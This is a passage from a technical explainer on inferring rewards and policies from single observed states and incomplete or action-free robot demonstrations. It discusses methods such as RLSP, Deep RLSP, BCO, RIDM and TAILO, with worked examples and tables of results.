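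RLSP does the same calculation for every history that could have produced the observed state. Let $s_0$ be that state, $\tau$ a history of $T$ steps that ends in it, and $r(s) = \omega^\top \phi(s)$ a reward with features $\phi$ and unknown weights $\omega$. The algorithm looks for the weights that maximise

$$p(s_0 \mid \omega) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \omega).$$

The algorithm improves the reward weights in small steps. For each possible history, it calculates the change that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would make if that history were a recorded demonstration. It then averages these changes, counting a history more heavily if it is more probable given the observed state and the current weights. Shah and colleagues calculate the average exactly, which requires known dynamics, hand-written features and few enough states to go through them all.

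The inferred reward is of little use by itself because it usually rates the observed state highest, so a robot that starts there would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore added it to an incomplete instruction and adjusted the balance between the two. They compared RLSP with two alternatives, one that penalizes any change to the features of the observed state and one that penalizes making other states harder to reach. The table shows which methods behaved as intended in small simulated worlds.

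| Observed state | Intended behaviour | RLSP | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact vase near Alice's route | Go round it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Toy train moving along a track | Don't step on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two apples in a basket | Collect more apples | Yes | No | No |
| Train running, one of two batteries used | Keep it running | Yes | No | No |
| Intact vase far from Alice's route | Go round it | No | Yes | Yes |

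In the apple and battery worlds, the robot has to change something, so a method that only penalises change can't succeed. But RLSP didn't recover Alice's preferences exactly. In the battery world, it inferred that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either would explain why one battery was gone.

RLSP learned almost nothing about the far-away vase, because Alice would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. When Shah and colleagues didn't tell the algorithm where Alice had started, the robot did avoid the vase, because some of the possible starting points would have led her past it. This was luck rather than better inference, since the real Alice had never been near the vase.

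The algorithm also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, almost any goal could explain the little she did. If it is too long, the algorithm still infers correctly about the vase, but it wrongly concludes that Alice doesn't care much about apples, because someone who did would have collected more than two in 100 steps.

A state also reflects what people had the time and ability to do. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Bob, whose room is untidy because he is busy. It would be hard to infer from the room how tidy he wants it.

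### Simulating the past backwards

A simulated animal's joints have continuous positions and velocities, so its possible histories cannot all be enumerated. Lindner and colleagues instead sample histories backwards from the observed state. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, does this with two neural networks. One predicts the last action from the current state, and the other predicts the previous state from the current state and that action. Alternating between them produces a history one step at a time.

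Each update of the weights has three parts:

1. Simulate $T$ steps backwards from $s_0$ and add up the features of all the states in the resulting history.
2. Go to the earliest state in that history, $s_{-T}$, simulate $T$ steps forwards with a policy trained on the current reward, and add up the features again.
3. Subtract the forward total from the backward total and move the weights in the direction of the difference.

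In symbols, the estimated gradient is

$$\nabla_\omega \ln p(s_0 \mid \omega) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\!\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\!\left[\sum_{t=-T}^{0}\phi(s'_t)\right]\right].$$

Suppose the only feature is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken, $T$ is 3, and the current reward wrongly favours breaking the vase. The backward history ends with an intact vase, so the vase was intact in all four states and the feature total is 4. In the forward run, the policy breaks the vase at the first step, so the total is 1. The difference of 3 raises the weight on an intact vase. Once the policy leaves the vase alone, both totals are 4 and the updates stop.

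They would also stop if nothing happened in the backward history and the policy did nothing. Lindner and colleagues did not run into this problem in their experiments, but say that avoiding it could require information about where the expert started. Deep RLSP mostly discards that information because it trains the backward networks on varied data rather than only on runs from the expert's likely starting states.

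The features come from a network that learns to encode each state as 30 numbers and to reconstruct the state from them. A single state could not teach the program which features matter. A flexible network that learned the whole reward from one state might reward only that exact state.

The backward simulation starts at one step ($T = 1$). The program adds a step once the updates are small enough, or after ten updates, until $T$ reaches 10. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual growth crucial, because short histories are easier to match and accumulate fewer errors from the learned networks. Longer simulations, of up to 30 steps, gave worse results. The simulated histories looked reasonable for about ten steps, after which the backward network's errors grew much larger.

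Deep RLSP learns to simulate backwards in time but relies on an existing simulator to run forwards. It also uses the simulator to correct its stored data. For each transition in a simulated history, it resets the simulator to the earlier state, executes the action and stores the actual result. When Lindner and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned forward model, the resulting policies did not work in the actual environment. Using this method to learn from a single observed state on a physical robot would therefore require a good simulator.

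### How well one state works

To test the algorithm, Lindner and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward for each task and took states from its runs. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from those states, and they then trained a new policy on that reward for much longer. The table gives the average true return after one observed state, over three training runs, with the standard error in brackets. The similarity method ignores the past and rewards states whose features resemble those of the observed state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the classifier method mentioned earlier, also received the expert's action and the next state.

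| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Similarity | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

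On the pendulum, the average of 303 is misleading. Scores in this task can't be negative, so with three runs the standard error can only be this close to the mean if one run scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. With 50 states, the average was still only 339. A pendulum under random commands falls almost at once, so a backward network trained on random runs never learns how a balanced pendulum moves. For this task only, Lindner and colleagues added expert runs to Deep RLSP's training data, which makes the result weak evidence for learning from one state.

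The similarity method had higher averages on both running tasks, but the difference is convincing only for running backwards. For running forwards, the difference is smaller than either standard error. With ten observed states, Deep RLSP averaged 6,917 on running forwards and the similarity method averaged 6,245, and Deep RLSP's results varied much less between runs.

The reason why similarity works for running but not for balancing probably lies in its formula,

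$$r(s) = \frac{\phi(s_0)^\top \phi(s)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert}.$$

This formula rewards large features in the same direction as those of the observed state, not closeness to that state. Suppose the only feature is speed and the expert was moving at 5 metres per second. A state at 10 metres per second earns twice the reward of one at 5, which is harmless if the task is to run fast. But suppose the only feature is tilt and the expert's pole was leaning 0.1 degrees to the right. The formula then rewards leaning further to the right, which encourages the learner to let the pole fall. If the pole was exactly upright, the feature is zero and the formula gives no guidance.

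The learned features are not simply speed and tilt, so this is only a likely explanation for the pendulum. But Lindner and colleagues found the same fault in the room with the vase. There, the feature was the number of broken vases, which was zero in the observed state, so the similarity method gave it no weight and the robot broke the vase. Deep RLSP avoided the mistake because it compares the observed outcome with the outcome a policy would otherwise have produced.

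The advantage of simulating the past was clearer for unusual movements. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well, although it sometimes fell, while the similarity method produced no similar behavior. The joints were moving slowly in the observed state, so the cheetah was probably not just passing through the pose during a somersault. A state from the middle of a jump was less informative, and Deep RLSP needed 50 such states to match the original movement reasonably well.

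Lindner and colleagues judged these movements by watching videos, because they tried to measure the similarity and got inconclusive results. They also report that policies trained longer on the inferred rewards did worse, and that in the balancing task these policies tended to fall over or flip forwards. The inferred reward could therefore guide a short training run but did not fully describe the movement, so it would be risky to treat it as a general statement of the expert's aim.

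### A snapshot taken partway

RLSP treats the observed state as the end of the expert's activity. In a photograph of someone crossing a room, both the start and the destination are missing. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, infer the destination $g$ from a single state $x$ somewhere along the way. They add up the paths from every possible start $s$ that pass through $x$ and end at $g$:

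$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{s}\;\sum_{\text{paths through } x} \frac{1}{\text{length}}\; p(\text{path} \mid s, g)\; p(s).$$

Multiplying by the prior $p(g)$ then gives the probability of each destination, up to a common factor. The term $1/\text{length}$ comes from assuming that the snapshot was equally likely to be taken at any point on the path. If the person's path to a nearby gem has 5 squares and the path to a distant gem has 20, the probability of seeing them in a particular square is 1/5 on the short path and 1/20 on the long one. If that square lies on both paths and the gems are otherwise equally likely, the nearby gem has a probability of 0.8. In a recording, the steps that two routes share don't help tell their destinations apart, but a snapshot from the shared part can still favour the shorter route. The term is wrong if the snapshot isn't taken at random, for example if a camera at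 the door always takes the picture.

The sum can be estimated by simulating journeys from random starts and keeping those that pass through $x$, but nearly all of them miss it. Chandra and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind needed more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal on a grid of 49 squares. Their own method borrows from computer graphics, where programs trace light rays backwards from the camera because few rays from a lamp reach it. The method simulates the agent forwards from $x$ to the goal, then extends the path backwards from $x$ one square at a time, preferring squares from which the agent would probably have moved to the next one.

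Without a correction, this preference would bias the answer. Suppose the program picks a previous square with probability 0.5, and an agent in that square would have moved to the next one with probability 0.8. The program then multiplies the weight of the path by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$. A similar correction lets it randomly stop extending a path, so it doesn't have to follow unlikely histories for ever. If possible starts are rare, the program can also simulate some paths forwards from them and join these to the backward paths where they meet. Because the weights come from the forward dynamics and a planner, the way the program picks earlier squares affects how noisy the estimate is but not the value it converges to. A learned backward model has no such correction, so patterns of behaviour in its training data can bias its estimates.

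The method gives usable answers from ten samples per goal. Chandra and colleagues compared these answers with estimates from 1,000 samples. They scored the difference from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for no overlap. On the simple grid with an unknown start, the difference was 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the older method with ten samples. On puzzles with locked doors and keys, it was between 0.11 and 0.16, compared with about 0.4 for the older method. On a task that involved inferring an unfinished word from letter blocks, it was 0.36, so ten samples were too few for a precise answer. When the reference was 10,000 samples from the older method, the differences on the key puzzles rose to between 0.31 and 0.41. Some of this difference may be noise in the reference, because the older method rejects most of its samples.

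To test whether people make the same inferences as the program, Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 participants for each of three experiments. After a sample video and a comprehension check, participants judged an agent's goal from single snapshots. In the block task, they also judged which blocks the person had touched before an interruption. The program's probabilities correlated strongly with participants' answers in all three experiments. The comparison left out some positions in the key puzzles that an agent would have no reason to visit, because they confused people. The agreement shows that the program reproduces human intuition about sensible agents, as Chandra and colleagues intended, but not that its inferences are correct, since people can misread a snapshot too.

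The remaining computation comes from planning and from the list of goals. The program evaluates every goal separately, so twice as many goals take twice as long, and for each sample the planner must compute how likely an agent is to make each move. With continuous motion, the program must also reverse the physics. In a further test, the snapshot showed the position of a cart and the angle of a pole balanced on it, but not how fast either was moving. Chandra and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the physics in reverse and compared 121 combinations of speeds. When the pole had nearly fallen, the program inferred that it was falling fast and that the cart was moving to catch it. This inference relied on an existing controller for the cart, which supplied the probability of each command. A learner given a single recording of an unknown task has no such controller.

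## Filling in missing actions and missing stretches of a run

If a video shows the states of a run but not the actions, a robot can often infer the actions. It can move its own arm, record what each command does, and look for a command that produces the change in the video. A missing stretch of time is harder to fill in. The learner has to average over what might have happened or use other recordings.

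### Labelling the actions

Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, give a procedure for the first problem, known as BCO:

1. The robot sends random commands and stores each one with the states before and after it.
2. It fits an inverse dynamics model $p_\theta(a \mid s, s')$ to this data.
3. For every pair of successive states in the demonstration, it looks up the most likely action, $\tilde a_t = \arg\max_a p_\theta(a \mid s_t, s_{t+1})$.
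4. It clones the demonstration as if these labels were the expert's actions.
5. If more practice is possible, it runs the clone, adds the new data to the old, and returns to step 2.

The inverse dynamics model receives only the variables that describe the robot's own body, such as its joint angles. The robot can therefore complete the first two steps before it sees a demonstration, and reuse the model for the next task.

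Torabi and colleagues compared BCO, without the fifth step, with two methods that received the expert's actions, one of them GAIL. With ten demonstrations, BCO matched the expert at balancing a pole on a cart after 1,000 practice steps. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, BCO needed 500,000 practice steps to do almost as well as GAIL. The other two methods needed at least 40 times as much practice as BCO to do as well. BCO did worse than both at driving a car up a hill, possibly because random driving seldom takes the car to the states in the demonstration.

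The fifth step addresses this weakness. A roughly correct clone visits states closer to the expert's than random commands do, so its practice improves the model in the states where it has to label the expert's actions. Repetition improved the results but required much more practice. In a target-reaching task with one demonstration, the robot began with 5,000 random steps and added only 10 per repetition. By the time the policy stopped improving, the robot had taken about 210,000 further steps on average, 42 times the initial practice.

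### When several actions fit

Different commands can sometimes produce the same change. BCO fits a bell curve to each continuous command, so the most likely value is the mean. Suppose a robot's wrist can turn half a circle clockwise or anticlockwise and end in the same orientation. If the robot practised both turns equally often, the mean is no turn at all, which would not produce the change.

Choosing the single most likely action avoids the averaging, but the result still depends on how the robot practised, as it does with a backward model. Suppose a video shows the cup on the table in one frame and in the gripper in the next. The expert closed the gripper slowly, which works 90% of the time, while closing it fast works 45% of the time. If the robot practised the fast grip four times as often, it made twice as many successful fast grips as slow ones, so this method wrongly picks the fast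 grip.

| | Attempts | Successful grasps | Share of successful grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow grip | 20 | 18 | 1/3 |
| Fast grip | 80 | 36 | 2/3 |

The inverse dynamics model labels the frame as a fast grip, and the clone then drops half the cups the expert would have picked up. The label would have been correct if the robot had practised both grips equally often.

Either of two actions can safely be used as the label if they always lead to the same state and the state includes everything that matters later. A gripper's fingers are in the same position whether it squeezes a rigid cup with 5 newtons or 15. If the state contains only positions, the label may be the weaker squeeze, and the cup slips when the arm speeds up.

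### When the robot can't make the recorded movement

Sometimes no label is right, because the person in the recording moved in a way the robot can't. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, collect demonstrations from people who hold a gripper-shaped device, and use two learned models to check whether the robot could follow. The inverse dynamics model proposes a command for each recorded movement. A forward model then predicts where that command would take the robot's gripper. If the prediction $\tilde p$ is far from the recorded pose $p$, the movement is probably infeasible. With three coordinates for position and three for orientation, the score at each step is

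$$f_t = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6} \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_{t+1,d} - p_{t+1,d}|}{\sigma_f}\right),$$

where $\sigma_f$ sets how much error is tolerable.

Suppose the hand moves 30 centimetres sideways in one step and the robot can move only 10. With $\sigma_f$ at 10 centimetres, the sideways coordinate scores $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. If the other five coordinates match perfectly, the average is still 0.86, so a movement that the robot cannot make in one direction can get a high score. Discarding steps based on this average therefore requires a strict threshold. The alternative is to use the lowest of the six scores.

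Takahashi and colleagues also show the scores to the demonstrator afterwards and make the handle vibrate during movements that exceed the robot's limits. In tests with 15 participants and two tasks, their full method performed more than 3.2 times as well as learning without this feedback. But the feedback is only useful if the demonstrator can try again. With an existing recording, the learner can only give less weight to the steps the robot can't perform, which leaves a new gap when there is only one run.

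In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) judge feasibility without a model of the dynamics. They build on the version of the classifier method that compares pairs of successive states. While the robot practises, a second network learns to compress and reconstruct the robot's own transitions. If it reconstructs a demonstrated transition poorly, the robot has probably never made a similar movement, so that transition counts for less in training the classifier. More of the demonstration counts as the robot gains experience.

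In the simulated test, a point had to travel 8 metres without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives the share of successful trials, from 20 training runs with 10 trials each. WGAIfO is an existing method that learns a weight for each demonstration without considering feasibility.

| Demonstrations | Feasibility weights | WGAIfO | No weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, half of the runs too fast | 90% | 20% | 15% |
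| Five paths, two of them feasible | 100% | 20% | 50% |

The spread reported with the 90% figure is what one would expect if 18 training runs succeeded in every trial and two failed in every trial. If that happened, someone who trains only one policy could end up with one that always fails.

Both settings included feasible demonstrations that the robot could imitate instead of the infeasible ones. With a single infeasible run, weights can only pick out the easier parts. The method also can't distinguish a movement that is impossible from one the robot hasn't tried yet. Takebayashi and colleagues reduce this problem by relaxing the thresholds during training. Because they set the thresholds relative to the errors on the demonstrations themselves, part of the demonstration may pass even if the robot can perform none of it.

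### Following the recorded states

A learner that has a reward for the task doesn't need correct labels. Pavse, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *RIDM*, use one demonstration without actions as a moving target. At each step, the inverse dynamics model receives the robot's current state $s_t$ and the expert's next state, and its output is the command:

$$a_t = M_\theta(s_t,\, s^E_{t+1}).$$

The robot completes the run, adds up the reward and adjusts $\theta$ to increase it. The model can start from random parameters or from data that an existing policy has collected.

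Suppose the expert's cup rises 10 centimetres per step and the command is $k$ times the distance to the expert's next position. The learner's arm completes only 80% of each command. With $k = 1$, the arm soon trails the recording by a constant 2.5 centimetres, but with $k = 1.25$ it keeps up. RIDM finds a suitable $k$ from the reward alone, without estimating the arm's shortfall. It may choose a different $k$ if deviating from the expert earns more reward.

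On six simulated locomotion tasks, Pavse and colleagues gave the learner only joint angles and compared RIDM with a classifier method that also received the task reward. RIDM did better on every task except Ant, where the neural network may have had too many joints to control. Replacing the network with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule with a few adjustable gains, improved the result considerably.

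They then had simulated football robots imitate the walking of two rival teams' robots. RIDM's robots walked at 0.81 and 0.89 metres per second, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the originals. The comparison favours RIDM because its reward was mainly for speed, whereas the rival teams designed their robots to play football. On a real robot arm, the reward was minus the distance to the target, summed over the run, so values closer to zero are better.

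| Task | Arm's standard controller | RIDM | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | −36.57 | −11.94 | −5.64 |
| Pushing | −58.98 | −19.01 | −8.43 |
| Pouring | −15.67 | −5.87 | −2.31 |

The expert column uses the expert's own policy, and the other two follow the same recorded states. Tuning the controller closed between 73% and 80% of the gap to the expert. This is evidence that one recording without actions can guide a real arm. But RIDM needs the recording while it runs and picks its target from it by elapsed time, so the target doesn't change if somebody moves the cup.

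### When some actions survive

A recording may include actions for only some steps. Sun and Ma (2019), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Incomplete Demonstrations*, train the classifier on the complete state record alone and use the available actions for an additional reward. Their method, AGAIL, adds a third network called the guide. In states where the expert's action is known, the guide estimates how well the policy's action predicts it, and the learner receives a larger reward when the prediction is good. The weight of this reward equals the share of expert actions that are available.

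Sun and Ma removed actions at random from complete demonstrations and trained each policy six times. The table gives the average return.

| Task | GAIL, all actions | AGAIL, all actions | 25% missing | 50% missing | 75% missing | States only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 189 | 18 | 197 | 194 | 198 | 188 |
| Hopper | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 2,700 | 2,600 |
| Walker | 2,300 | 2,300 | 2,600 | 2,300 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
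| Humanoid | 509 | 586 | 571 | 549 | 542 | 545 |

Adding more actions steadily improved the return only on Humanoid, where using all of them raised it by 8% over using states alone. On Hopper, the return fell from 2,700 to 1,000 as more actions became available. Sun and Ma suggest that the demonstrated actions were poor because they came from an expert whose training was unstable. That can't be the whole explanation, since GAIL used all the actions and still scored 2,500 on Hopper and 189 on the pole.

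The guide itself may be part of the problem, because it rewards a policy for making the expert's action predictable, even if the policy acts differently. A policy that always steers left where the expert steers right makes the expert's action just as easy to predict as a policy that copies it. The test also removed actions at random. Mei and colleagues found that losing every action of a grasp harms cloned policies much more than losing the same number of actions in scattered gaps, so these results provide little evidence about a recording that lacks the grasp.

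### Averaging over a hidden stretch

An inverse dynamics model needs the states on both sides of an action, so it can't label a stretch in which the states are missing too. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples with Possibly Incomplete Trajectories* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a run from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$ in which the step from $s_2$ to $s_3$ is missing. Joining $s_1$ directly to $s_3$ to close the gap teaches false dynamics, because the action recorded in $s_1$ doesn't lead to $s_3$. Treating $s_2$ as the end of the run can teach the learner to stop halfway.

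For inferring a reward, the learner can instead add up the probabilities of all possible completions, as in Suresh and Doshi's objective. Bogert and Doshi's work on inverse reinforcement learning under occlusion uses expectation-maximisation, a general method for maximising such a sum. It alternates between two calculations:

- Given the current estimate of the reward, calculate the probability of each completion $Z$ of the visible part $Y$.
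- Given these probabilities, find the reward that best explains all the completed runs, counting each run in proportion to its probability.

In symbols, the new reward weights are

$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\omega \sum_Z P(Z \mid Y, \omega_{\text{old}})\, \log P(Y, Z \mid \omega).$$

Suppose a worker blocks the camera while the arm passes a tray, and the arm can go over the tray or round it. Let $p$ be the probability that the expert goes over, which depends on the unknown reward. The arm reappears after two seconds. That happens in 90% of runs over the tray and 30% of runs round it. If the learner starts with $p = 0.5$, the probability that this run went over is

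$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75 .$$

The second calculation adjusts the reward so that $p = 0.75$. Repeating both calculations gives 0.90, then 0.96, and eventually 1.

The final answer is far too confident. A two-second gap is only three times as likely if the arm went over, and one such gap can't show that the expert always goes over. The method becomes certain because it selects the single best-fitting reward, and the best fit is one where the arm goes over every time. This matters less with many runs, since some would take longer and keep $p$ below 1. With one run, the learner needs a prior over rewards to limit the estimate, as in Suresh and Doshi's version.

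If both routes take the same time, the estimate of $p$ stays at its starting value. If we start from $p = 0.5$, we infer that the hidden run went over with probability 0.5, and the best-fitting reward again has $p = 0.5$. Starting from 0.8 gives 0.8. A program would still report this starting guess as an estimate.

### Fitting fragments together

When several recordings of a motion exist, one may show what another lacks. The learner first has to work out where each fragment belongs. In the spline method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, fragment $i$ covers the interval $[a_i, b_i]$ of a shared path from 0 to 1. At a fraction $r$ of the way through the fragment's recording time, the motion has reached the point

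$$\tau_i(r) = a_i + (b_i - a_i)\,u_i(r)$$

on the path, where $u_i$ rises from 0 to 1 and allows the motion to speed up, slow down or pause. If a fragment covers 0.4 to 0.7 at an even pace, its midpoint lies at 0.55.

The program adjusts each fragment's interval and timing while holding the path fixed, then adjusts the path while holding the intervals and timing fixed, and repeats both steps. One complete recording provides the scale, since otherwise the program could stretch or compress the numbering without changing the fit. With only one pass, the average endpoint error rose from 0.035 to 0.081, and when the program didn't adjust the intervals at all, it rose to 0.207.

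The advantage reported earlier for aligning every fragment with one clean reference depends on how clean that reference is. When Zhang and colleagues bent each recording differently, so that none followed the true path, the reference method lost accuracy faster than the spline method and eventually did worse. The spline method would therefore suit a few untidy human recordings better than a set with one excellent example.

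A learner can also use a partial recording to guide practice without reconstructing the rest. Suppose someone moves a four-legged robot through a jump by hand. The log records the body's path but nothing useful about the legs. If a classifier compares only the body's path, the learner is free to find leg movements that produce it.

A rough demonstration may be impossible to match, in which case a good classifier can always distinguish the learner's attempts from the demonstration. An attempt that misses by 30 centimetres and one that misses by 5 then both score close to zero, so the learner gets almost no reward for improving. WASABI, a 2022 method for rough partial demonstrations, instead uses a Wasserstein score, which can change only gradually between nearby states, so the closer attempt can still earn more.

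### Borrowing the missing stretch

When there is only one incomplete demonstration of a task, there may still be many recordings of the same robot made for other purposes. TAILO, a four-step method from Yan and colleagues, assumes that some stretches of these recordings show behaviour that suits the task. It uses the expert's states to find those stretches and copies the actions from them, so the demonstration doesn't need to include actions.

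1. Train a classifier to separate the expert's states from the supplementary ones. Since some supplementary states may be just as good as the expert's, the training assumes that a fixed share of them is, 20% in the experiments, and corrects the penalty accordingly.
2. Average the classifier's scores over each supplementary run and keep the 80% of runs with the lowest averages. These are safe examples of what the expert does not do.
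3. Train a new classifier $c(s)$ on the expert's states and the safe examples, and convert its output into a score $R(s) = \log c(s) - \log(1 - c(s))$.
4. Clone all the supplementary data, but count each action according to the scores of the states that follow it.

The weight in the last step is

$$W(s_i,a_i) = \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} \gamma^j\, e^{\alpha R(s_{i+j})},$$

where $\alpha$, set to 1.25, controls how strongly the method favours expert-like states. After the end of a recording, the sum repeats its last state indefinitely.

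Suppose two supplementary runs have three states each. For the first two states of both runs, the classifier outputs $c = 0.5$, its most uncertain value, so each term is 1. The first run ends in a state with $c = 0.9$, which contributes $9^{1.25} \approx 15.6$ each time it repeats. The second ends in a state with $c = 0.1$, which contributes 0.064. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action has a weight of about 128 in the first run and 2.4 in the second. The clone therefore mostly copies the run that ends well, even from states where the two look alike. When Yan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, so that only the current state counted, the results were much worse.

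### The test with cut expert runs

Yan and colleagues tested TAILO on four simulated robots that run or hop: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d. They kept only the first $x$ and last $y$ states of one 1,000-state expert run, with $(x, y)$ equal to (1, 100), (10, 90), (50, 50), (90, 10) and (100, 1), so about 90% of the run was missing each time. Across three training runs per setting, TAILO was the most stable method and often did about as well as with the whole expert run. Two established methods, SMODICE and LobsDICE, were unstable.

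This result is less surprising given the supplementary data, which contained 200 complete expert runs with their actions as well as a million steps of random behaviour. TAILO only had to recognise the expert runs, not infer what the expert did in the missing 900 steps. In a separate test, it also beat the other methods with 40 expert runs, but a learner with only a single demonstration has no supplementary expert runs to find.

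Running and hopping also make this test easier. Yan and colleagues note that Hopper's state leaves out the distance travelled, so the expert's states roughly repeat with every hop. A hundred consecutive steps can therefore show much of what happens in the rest of the run. The cup recording contains only one lift, so if the middle is missing, the method would depend on finding supplementary runs that lift a cup and bring it to the shelf.

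SMODICE and LobsDICE are distribution-matching methods that work from recorded data alone. SMODICE compares single states and LobsDICE compares pairs. Both derive a score from a classifier, then use it to calculate a value $V(s)$ for every state, and finally use the values to weight the actions for cloning. In its usual form, SMODICE chooses $V$ to minimise

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)] + \log \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\!\left[e^{R(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)}\right],$$

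where the second average runs over the supplementary transitions.

Removing the middle of the expert run affects this calculation through $R$. For SMODICE, $R(s)$ is the logarithm of how often the expert visits a state relative to the supplementary data, so states in the missing middle get a low score, as in the classifier methods described earlier. Yan and colleagues do not fully analyze this case, but they cite earlier work that attributes the problem to hidden states and a classifier that overfits the few remaining ones. TAILO's classifier also gives the missing states low scores, but its weights reduce the effect because they take later states into account. With $\gamma = 0.998$, as in these experiments, a good state 400 steps later still counts for 45% of its full value.

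A gap in the supplementary data causes a more definite failure. Suppose a supplementary run goes through $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$, no state occurs twice, and the step from $s_2$ to $s_3$ is missing. The two remaining steps contribute

$$e^{R(s_1) + \gamma V(s_2) - V(s_1)} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{R(s_3) + \gamma V(s_4) - V(s_3)}.$$

In a complete run, $V(s_2)$ would appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the minimum would balance the two. Here it appears only with a plus sign, so lowering it always reduces the total. Likewise, raising $V(s_3)$ always reduces the total, so neither value has a finite optimum.

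In practice, a neural network gives similar values to similar states, which sometimes keeps the values stable. When Yan and colleagues removed one transition in every 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20, SMODICE and LobsDICE often collapsed, and some runs stopped with numerical errors. TAILO remained largely stable because it does not fit such values. It computes its weights from long sums, which change little when a few terms are removed.

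### When the recording stops

A log can stop because the task is finished or because somebody switched off the recorder, and the last state should be handled differently in each case. Reinforcement learning from recorded steps usually estimates the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $r + \gamma V(s')$. When the task is finished there is no next state, so the estimate is just $r$. If the cup log stops 10 centimetres short of the shelf and the program treats this as the end of the task, it sets the value of everything that follows to zero, and carrying the cup towards the shelf appears to have no value. The program should instead keep $\gamma V(s')$ and treat it as unknown, like the value at the cut in the earlier calculations of reward. The same applies to practice runs that stop at a time limit.

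Adversarial imitation also has a problem with how runs end, even when every recording is complete. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem. Takebayashi and colleagues use the common reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimated probability that a step came from the expert. This reward is never negative, so a learner may delay finishing to collect more of it.

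Suppose an attempt ends when the cup is on the shelf or after 200 steps, whichever comes first. A learner that imitates the expert well, with $D = 0.5$, finishes in 20 steps and earns $20 \times 0.69 \approx 14$. A learner that hovers in front of the shelf looks much less like the expert, with $D = 0.2$, but earns a higher total of $200 \times 0.22 \approx 45$ because it collects reward for all 200 steps.

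Changing the reward to $\log D$ reverses the bias, because every step now has a negative reward. The good imitation scores $20 \times (-0.69) \approx -14$, while a learner that knocks the cup over and ends the attempt after two steps, with $D = 0.1$, scores $2 \times (-2.3) \approx -4.6$, so failing quickly becomes the best option. The classifier reward given earlier, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, but $D$ is usually below 0.5 early in training, so most steps still have a negative reward and the learner again has an incentive to fail quickly.

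These biases can go unnoticed in tests where they happen to favour the right behaviour. If a robot should keep walking until the time limit, a reward for every step helps, because falling ends the rewards. In Takebayashi and colleagues' test, breaking the speed limit ended an attempt but reaching the goal did not, so the learner gained nothing by delaying its arrival.

One remedy treats the time after the ending as part of the run. The program adds a state that means "finished" and repeats it up to the time limit in both the expert's and the learner's runs, and the classifier scores it like any other state. In the cup example with the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the good imitation then earns 0.69 in each of 200 steps, about 139 in all, while hovering still earns 45. The final state for a cup on the floor must differ from the one for a cup on the shelf, or a quick failure will earn the same reward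 as success.

This remedy is harmful when a demonstration stops early. Adding "finished" after the last frame trains the classifier to treat a cup 10 centimetres from the shelf as the expert's end point, so the learner gets the most reward by stopping there too. TAILO's repetition of the last state relies on a similar assumption about the supplementary runs. With $\gamma = 0.998$, the repeated state counts 500 times in the weight of the last action, so a good run cut off at an awkward moment can lose much of its influence. Before using either method, someone has to check whether each recording continues to the end of the task.

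## Using backward models to find ways back to the demonstration

Even a demonstration with every action recorded contains no example of what to do two centimetres to the side of its path. A backward model can supply such examples. The program starts from a demonstrated state and uses the model to predict a state and action that could have come just before it. It then repeats this step from each predicted state. If the predictions are right, taking the predicted actions in forward order leads back to the demonstration, so each action can serve as a training label for a state the expert never visited. Once the learner is back on the demonstrated path, it can copy the expert.

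Suppose a gripper moves between 15 squares of a table. The expert moves right along the middle row, from b1 to the cup at b5. In the grid, double arrows show the expert's moves and single arrows show two paths that a program generated backwards from b3.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | | → | ↓ | | |
| b | ⇒ | ⇒ | ⇒ | ⇒ | cup |
| c | | | ↑ | ← | |

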